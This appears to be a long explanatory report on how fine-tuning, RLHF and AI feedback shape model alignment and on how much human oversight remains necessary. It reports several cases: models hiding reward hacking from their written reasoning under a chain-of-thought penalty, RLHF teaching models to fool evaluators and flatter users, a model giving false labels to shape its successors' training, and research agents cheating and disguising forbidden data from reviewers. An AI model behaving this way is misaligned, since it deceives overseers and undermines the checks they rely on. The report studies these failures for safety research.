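In the best-known of these comparisons, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 11 billion weights on two tasks, each in a text version and a version with images. In a card game, the model had to write an equation that combined the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model used compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

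The table shows success under the changed rules, measured per game for cards and per step for navigation:

| Task | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

SFT made the model worse at every task once the rule changed. It scored 1.3 percent on the navigation task, which is worse than random guessing, so it presumably kept answering with compass directions after the prompt told it not to, an almost pure case of superficial learning.

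The results for reinforcement learning are weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the card game, reinforcement learning added only about three points, and the model still failed about 85 percent of the time. Chu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on a model that had already been through SFT, and found that the model needed this first step to produce answers in a stable format. So the study shows that a lot of SFT on one rule is harmful and that reinforcement learning is a better way to continue, but not that reinforcement learning could do without SFT.

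### Giving SFT the same data

Later studies question whether such comparisons were fair to SFT. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues' examples contained no long written reasoning, and that another influential study trained its SFT models only briefly. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT can match or beat reinforcement learning when the data is suitable. It also notes that reinforcement learning often makes little progress on hard problems unless the model has first been trained on good examples, because there are too few successes to reward.

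Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tried to compare reinforcement learning and SFT on more equal amounts of data. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, then tested it on twelve benchmarks in other areas, such as science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on the same problems did worse, but it had used only one correct solution per problem, while reinforcement learning had used eight of the model's own attempts.

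The researchers therefore enlarged the SFT dataset. With about 39,000 correct solutions, the same number found during reinforcement learning, SFT came close to reinforcement learning on the outside benchmarks. When they added about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, so that SFT used as many attempts as reinforcement learning, SFT matched its performance. Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong attempts helped because many still contained correct steps. The larger datasets also included more of the rarer solution methods, and the trained models used these methods to solve more problems outside mathematics.

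In the smaller datasets, solutions from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, carried over less well than those from the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning. In the best large dataset, 90 percent of the solutions came from that version and 10 percent from Qwen3-14B, and SFT on this mixture beat reinforcement learning.

This weakens the claim that SFT only memorises, but it doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary. Nine tenths of the winning examples came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, so SFT can evidently pass on what a model learned through earlier reinforcement learning.

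The averages may also partly reflect answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2 percent, about what guessing would give. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 45.7 percent, while SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem lowered it to 1.1 percent. That is well below chance, so the grading program probably couldn't read many of the model's answers. Some of what these studies count as deeper generalisation may just be a habit of stating answers in the expected form.

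*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation for why the source matters. Among models that had learned a new task equally well, those trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten less of what they knew before. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the base model's, measured by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning tends to move a model less because it trains on the model's own attempts. But developers can also choose SFT examples close to what the model would write, as Hou and colleagues did, so the advantage comes from the data at least as much as from the method.

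### Comparing the methods on alignment

Cards and mathematics are very different from honesty or restraint. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on alignment itself in *SIGMA*, without any human ratings. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a model spec adapted partly from Claude's constitution and had it write 14,274 prompts about ethical dilemmas, with criteria for grading the answers to each. The same model then graded its own answers against those criteria and the spec.

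For SFT, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt with the spec in view, and the researchers trained it on the best one, including its reasoning. For reinforcement learning, they used the grades as the reward and graded only the final answer. They tested both versions on situations unlike the training, some of which involved tools:

| Test | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
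| Agentic misalignment | 79.1% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Help with harmful tasks (score out of 100) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Power-seeking answers | 56.6% | 19.7% | 28.9% |
| Right answer after a user disputes it | 84.2% | 86.3% | 85.9% |

SFT did as well as reinforcement learning or better on all four. Its examples helped, because they came from a model that was reading the spec and included reasoning to copy. Picking the best of 16 answers also makes SFT similar to reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own answers and a grader decides which ones to keep.

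SFT is less dependable on examples the model didn't write itself. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that one safety dataset for reasoning models, STAR-1, improved safety, while two others had little effect or made it worse. It concludes that reinforcement learning is the more general method. When Zhang and colleagues trained their own model on STAR-1, its agentic misalignment was still 27.2 percent, compared with 3.8 percent after SFT on the model's own best answers. Disagreements about SFT versus reinforcement learning are therefore often about who wrote the answers and how well they were graded.

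### How raters can reward appearance

In the standard formula for raters' choices, only the difference between two answers' rewards matters:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t).

Suppose answer A is worse than B by 1 point in substance but better by 2 points in style, and raters give style a weight of 0.8 relative to substance. The difference in reward is −1 + 0.8 × 2 = 0.6, and σ(0.6) is about 0.65, so raters prefer A about 65 percent of the time. They would choose A more often than B at any style weight above 0.5, even if they care more about substance than style.

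More ratings won't fix it. A million comparisons by the same kind of rater would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.6.

Training then magnifies the preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard result for an ideal version of RLHF, in which the trained model gives answer y with a probability proportional to

P_base(y) × e^(βr(y)).

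Here β sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If the model starts out writing answers like A and B equally often, after training at β = 1 it writes answers like A 65 percent of the time. This rises to 95 percent at β = 5 and 99.8 percent at β = 10, so a mild bias in the raters can lead the model to favour A almost always.

The formula multiplies the probabilities the model already had, so an answer with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards. In this idealised form, RLHF selects among existing behaviours rather than adding new ones, which is what the superficial alignment hypothesis says alignment does. Real training can depart from this ideal because it adjusts weights that many answers share.

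Length is the clearest example of style passing for quality. Prasann Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over SFT. Part of that improvement may be real, since longer answers often contain more information, but a reward model that favors length will also reward padding.

More worryingly, training on human ratings may make a model better at hiding its mistakes. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 by having people with limited time evaluate a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. After ordinary RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but the evaluators accepted more of its wrong answers. The models that imitated ChatGPT had fooled raters by copying a confident style, whereas this model learned to be convincing through training on the ratings.

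### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means going along with what a user believes even when it is wrong. Shapira and colleagues show when RLHF makes it worse. For weak training pressure, the share of answers that endorse a false belief changes by roughly

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting),

where p is the share before training. If raters like being agreed with, the last term is positive and sycophancy grows. The middle term is largest when the model is undecided. A model that endorses a false belief half the time is about 13 times as exposed as one that does so 2 percent of the time, so the pressure to flatter does most damage where the model is least sure of the facts.

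The same thing happens without reinforcement learning if a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. A model trained with SFT on answers chosen this way would also inherit the bias. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that the model's behaviour shifted accordingly in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting a small penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. This requires the developer to know which prompts contain a false belief, which is easier in a benchmark than in a personal conversation, such as one about the user's marriage.

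The best-documented failure of this kind in a real product is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025 and began withdrawing within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

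OpenAI's tests didn't stop the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, which isn't surprising, since it measured whether people liked the model and the new reward had trained the model to be liked. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

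OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and the update combined several changes, so it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. By OpenAI's account, another reward had been limiting sycophancy, so the case isn't a simple argument against reward training. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. In 2026, Shapira and colleagues still cited evidence of sycophancy in leading models.

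### Penalising the words instead of the act

Bad training signals can come from sources other than people. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts (reward hacking) to the model's written reasoning. Google intended the penalty to discourage the shortcuts, but a model can also avoid it by no longer mentioning them.

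The model seems to have learned this. Over the run, terms associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The run was small and not part of any released model, but Google isn't the only company to have made this mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT,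 demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected two other models.

Anyone who judged Google's model by its reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also excluded the reasoning when they graded answers for reinforcement learning.

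How deep training goes therefore seems to depend on what the people or programs giving the feedback can detect. ChatGPT's users knew whether they liked an answer, but often couldn't tell whether it was good for them. A program that checks only the final number in a math problem will reward a lucky guess as readily as a sound argument. Human raters with enough time and knowledge may catch things that no program checks for, and training on their ratings can then change more than a model's style.

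Zhang and colleagues' experiments illustrate this on a small scale, without human raters. Rewarding the model only for following the general principles in its spec raised its score for willingness to help with harmful tasks from 22.6 to 26.7. Rewarding it only for meeting the criteria written for each dilemma lowered that score to 16.1 but hardly reduced agentic misalignment. Only the two rewards together improved results on both tests. The criteria covered details that the general principles could leave out, such as whether anyone had authorised the model to act.

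## Which kinds of human feedback are still needed?

Human feedback covers at least four jobs: writing example answers, ranking answers the model has written, stating what the developer wants and why, and checking whether the training worked. Models can now write most of the examples and do much of the ranking. The case for leaving the last two jobs to them is much weaker, although AI has begun to take over parts of both.

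### A thousand examples against a million comparisons

Ranking was always the largest job. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank 4 to 9 answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36, for a total of roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million across the 33,000 prompts.

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected 27,540 written examples and 1,418,091 comparisons for its chat models, more than 50 comparisons per example. It had set aside millions of examples from other datasets because fewer, better examples produced better results, a finding it compared to LIMA's. It then stopped buying written answers. When the team checked 180 examples by hand, the model's answers were often as good as the annotators', which suggested that the money would be better spent on comparisons. The reward models were still improving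 with more comparisons when the project ended.

Published prices are rough. *Ch12. Synthetic Data*, a set of unofficial notes on Lambert's book, gives $5 to $50 for a person to write an answer and $1 to $10 for a person to compare answers in 2022, and less than a cent for either when a model does it. *The Economics of Alignment*, a blog post, puts a human comparison at up to $0.67, citing a 2024 paper by Lee and colleagues.

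| Work | Price per item | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 written answers | $5 to $50 | $5,000 to $50,000 |
| 1 million human comparisons, higher estimate | $1 to $10 | $1 million to $10 million |
| 1 million human comparisons, lower estimate | $0.67 | $670,000 |
| 1 million comparisons by a model | under $0.01 | under $10,000 |

The human comparisons therefore cost between 13 and 2,000 times as much as the examples. The range is too wide to be much use for budgeting, but even the low end explains why LIMA's result attracted so much interest. Meta probably paid more than the lower estimate, since its comparisons involved long conversations. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a newsletter article from the week of the release, gives two inconsistent guesses at Meta's bill, about $25 million in its summary and a corrected $8 million or more further down. These come to roughly $6 to $18 per comparison.

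Comparisons also go out of date. As a chat model improves, it writes answers unlike those its reward model learned from, and the reward model becomes less accurate. Meta therefore collected new comparisons every week, using answers from its latest models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta was still collecting new human preferences in each round of training, and that annotators sometimes also edited the better answer to produce a third that improved on it.

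### What LIMA's thousand replaced

LIMA's examples replaced a much larger set of written answers, at least for teaching a helpful tone and layout. They replaced less of the human ranking of answers than it seems, because many were chosen using forum votes. Zhou and colleagues used a Stack Exchange answer only if it was the top answer and had a score of at least 10, so the 400 they used had at least 4,000 net votes in total. Those votes were free, but somebody had to decide which ones to trust. Popular Reddit answers tended to be jokes or trolling, so the researchers picked their Reddit examples by hand.

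LIMA's training examples also did not reduce the need for people to evaluate its outputs. Comparing it with five other models on 300 prompts took 1,500 human judgements, more than the number of examples in its training set.

Developers now get examples even more cheaply by having a stronger model write them. Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, says in a chapter summary that this has largely replaced human-written answers for instruction tuning, though people remain important for tasks at the edge of what models can do and for establishing which answers are correct. Some of the human feedback has only moved to an earlier stage, the training of the stronger model, as it did with the models that imitated ChatGPT.

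### Letting a model do the ranking

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) showed how a model could take over part of the ranking. To train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmlessness, the researchers used roughly ten written principles instead.

The researchers started with a model that had been trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model answered, criticised its answer against one of the principles, and rewrote it, often several times with different principles. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final versions. They then had the fine-tuned model write two answers to each harmful prompt, and asked a model which better fitted a principle. They trained a reward model on those choices and used it to train the fine-tuned model further with reinforcement learning, as in ordinary RLHF.

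Crowd workers preferred the model trained using principles to models trained on human labels for harmlessness. One reason is that crowd workers had earlier rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and models trained on those labels could get stuck being evasive for the rest of a conversation. For the new comparison, the researchers told crowd workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the test favoured the behaviour the principles were meant to produce.

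People still provided all the feedback on helpfulness, and crowd workers wrote many of the harmful prompts and judged the finished models. *Llama 2* reports about 44,000 comparisons for harmlessness and 122,000 for helpfulness in the public versions of Anthropic's earlier data. If the private data had similar proportions, the method replaced about a quarter of the human comparisons. Later work has gone further. For example, Qwen3.6-27B graded its own answers against a written spec.

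Manning's summary offers a rule of thumb for choosing between the two sources, which is that human preferences have high noise and low bias, while AI preferences have low noise and high bias. The difference matters because only noise averages out. If a judge has a systematic bias b and individual judgements scatter by σ, the expected squared error of an average over n independent judgements is

b² + σ²/n.

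As an invented example, suppose people's judgements have a bias of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a model's have a bias of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging 10 judgements gives a typical error of about 0.16 for people and 0.10 for the model. With 1,000 judgements, the error falls to about 0.03 for people but stays at about 0.10 for the model. If cost doesn't matter, the model is the better choice up to 25 judgements, and people are better beyond that.

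Human judgements are noisy, since InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. "Low bias" is more doubtful, because raters readily reward length and flattery. A developer can also combine human and model feedback. Ai2's *Hybrid Preferences* describes a system that predicts which comparisons would benefit most from a person's judgement and sends the rest to a model.

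### Judgements without any labels

Constitutional AI still needs a model that can already follow instructions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried to get judgements from a pretrained model without labels or examples of good judgement.

Their method starts with a pile of unlabelled claims, such as "this solution is correct" or "reply A is more helpful and harmless than reply B", and looks for the set of true-or-false labels that hangs together best. It gives each possible set a score,

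U = α × Σ log P(label | claim, all the other labels) − (number of contradictions),

where P is the pretrained model's probability and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when the model can guess each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all express one idea the model already has. The contradictions are simple ones, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without that penalty, the search might call every claim true, which would make each label very easy to guess.

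There are far too many possible sets to try them all. The algorithm therefore labels eight claims at random and then adds or revises one label at a time, repairing contradictions as it goes. It keeps changes that raise the score and, early on, some that lower it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had produced:

| Judgement | Accuracy with supplied labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
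|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% |

For the first three tasks, the supplied labels came from an answer key, so coming within about a point of them is impressive. People got only 60 percent of the blog posts right, so training on their labels would have limited the model's accuracy. The result in the last row is less surprising than it looks, because each supplied label was one person's opinion, while the test used the majority view of four people. The model may have done better mainly because it was less noisy.

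Wen and colleagues also used the method to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on them, and trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with that reward model. On average, the assistant did about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and programming. The production reward model for Claude 4 Opus judged the results, so they show agreement with Anthropic's existing standards but don't show that the company could have done without those standards.

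All this strongly supports the claim that pretraining gives models a good understanding of what people mean by "helpful" or "true". *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that such methods work because the most coherent labels are those the pretrained model can describe most briefly, and preferring them guards against overfitting. But the idea that is simplest for the model may not be the one the developer had in mind.

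To show this, Wen and colleagues pretended to like poems about the sun and used the method to judge which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing, because the model could not have learned their taste in pretraining.

A model that hasn't picked up what its developer wants will at least do badly on a simple test. A more worrying failure is when the method finds a coherent but wrong version of what the developer wants. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases with Llama 3.1 models. The paper tested a range of related methods, including a less compute-intensive stand-in for Wen and colleagues' labelling, but not the fine-tuning that followed it.

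When tested on whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Adding a note that a character agreed with a solution to a mathematics problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Many methods also assigned about as much confidence to contested political claims as to arithmetic. No method was reliable across the tests, and combining them helped only partly.

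On a real task, people might not notice that the model has sorted the examples by the wrong feature, because these methods are most useful where people can't supply the right answers. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to catch AIs that break the law in ways humans would miss.

### Why a model can't be the only judge of its values

When the task is to compare answers, the only logical rule in the formula for U is that A can't be better than B while B is better than A. If we reverse every label, so that the worse answer always wins, the new set still obeys this rule. Only the model's predictions about which labels go together distinguish good preferences from their opposite. If those predictions are wrong, the method will produce a consistent set of wrong judgements and give them a high score.

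Canavan and colleagues had a small version of this problem. Some of their methods produced a scale with "true" at one end and "false" at the other, but did not indicate which end was which. That is only one bit of information, but they had to get it from outside the method, by checking against correct answers.

A model may also share the faults it is supposed to catch, as Anthropic's reward model did in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments with ethical dilemmas. Claude Mythos Preview usually gave a false label when told that a true one would help train future models not to refuse. A developer that relied on such labels alone would let the model's current values determine what its successors learn.

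A reasonable objection is that people are poor judges too. They rewarded evasiveness and disagree with one another, and the blog-post task shows that a model's judgement can be much better than theirs. If models come to understand ethics better than the average crowd worker, insisting on human ratings could make the models worse.

That is a good argument against using crowd workers to rank answers, but somebody else still has to set the standard and look at the results. The ability to judge whether an answer fits a standard doesn't settle which standard to use. Bai and colleagues point out that developers can't avoid choosing principles, even if the choice is hidden in tens of thousands of labels that nobody could read and summarise. Wen and colleagues, whose method comes closest to doing without people, still expect humans to write the constitution and to check that the model interprets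 it as intended.

Anthropic divided the labour in much the same way in its work on blackmail. Claude wrote the training text, including the users' questions, while Anthropic supplied the constitution and its researchers designed the tests and wrote the instructions for each revision. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4 to write the text because, in their tests, the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they were trying to remove.

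### Agents that repair alignment failures

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study that automates much of what those researchers did. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and weakness to jailbreaks.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU and got back a score, then tried again. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Their score on each test was the share of the possible improvement they had achieved,

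(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

For each failure, the researchers combined the test scores using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root. Closing 90 percent of the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore gave a combined score of zero.

According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. In every case, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had not been told about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, with few exceptions, to Petri, an automated audit in which one model generates scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another.

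The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each proposal. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average and the human proposals closed 20 percent. The comparison favors the agents, because they could test and improve their ideas while the people could not, and because their figure is the best of about 150 attempts. More tellingly, agents performed about the same in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 that didn't. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher about $150, so developers seem to have little reason to pay people to search for fixes of this kind.

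The experiment closest to LIMA used a much stronger model. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent had produced a set of about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, that closed 65 percent of the gap on the Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72 percent. Llama 2 used almost 600 times as many human comparisons as the agent used examples.

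This is impressive, but it doesn't show that 2,400 examples can align a base model. The early version had already received some supervised training on alignment. The agent also picked its best attempt using the same kind of audit that produced the final score, which inflates that score. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The dataset was small, but it took dozens of full audits to produce.

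The checks on side effects were also fairly weak. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their tests could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. All of those methods passed.

A monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, agents retrained the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, they tried to disguise forbidden training data from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents made little effort to hide the cheating and wrote down much of what they were doing.

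People contributed mainly by deciding what to measure. They chose the ten failures and read about 25 questions and 25 answers from each test before including it. These choices mattered a great deal, because agents that worked towards a single test found methods that didn't generalise. Choosing the right measure becomes more important as agents get better at raising scores.

### Less human work, or different work?

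One view is that human effort is shrinking, and that people still do the specification and checking only because AI hasn't taken them over yet. A fair amount of evidence supports this. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human preference data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. In the August study, models did the auditing, graded the results, approved the code and looked for cheating. If human research ideas no longer help, human-designed tests may stop helping too.

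The other view is that people are moving from producing feedback to defining and verifying it. Lambert says that, apart from preferences, human data work now concentrates on writing prompts, which determine what a model is trained to do, and on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Professional workforces still produce data for the most popular models. A smaller contract for preference data costs around $500,000, with the data arriving over about six weeks, and developers throw away much of the early material. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also expect people to choose or build the tests, agents to search for methods, and people to refine what the agents find.

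Spending figures would help to decide between these views, but developers keep them private. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and says that nobody outside the companies knows how the latest models balance human and AI preferences. Even a high total wouldn't settle the matter, because it could include money spent on capability, such as paying experts to write difficult programming problems. We would still know little about how much human judgement goes into making the models safe.

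The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate the number of human judgements from their importance. The number needed to train a model to a given standard has almost certainly fallen. But a careless sentence in a constitution can do much more harm than one careless label among a million, because it can affect every answer a model grades. Bai and colleagues similarly argue that their ten principles deserve careful study because they contain so little information. The money saved could pay for that study. At the lower estimate, a million comparisons cost as much as 4,500 hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour, or about two people working for a year.

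Higher standards also require more checking. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 answers with no failures. If having a person judge each answer costs the same as a comparison, $1 to $10, the test costs $30,000 to $300,000, six times as much as writing a thousand examples. A model can grade the answers for far less, but a person still has to check a sample of its grades, because automated graders miss some failures that people recognise.

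Agents and graders cannot work on a failure until someone has thought to measure it. For example, none of OpenAI's release tests for the sycophantic GPT-4o update measured sycophancy.
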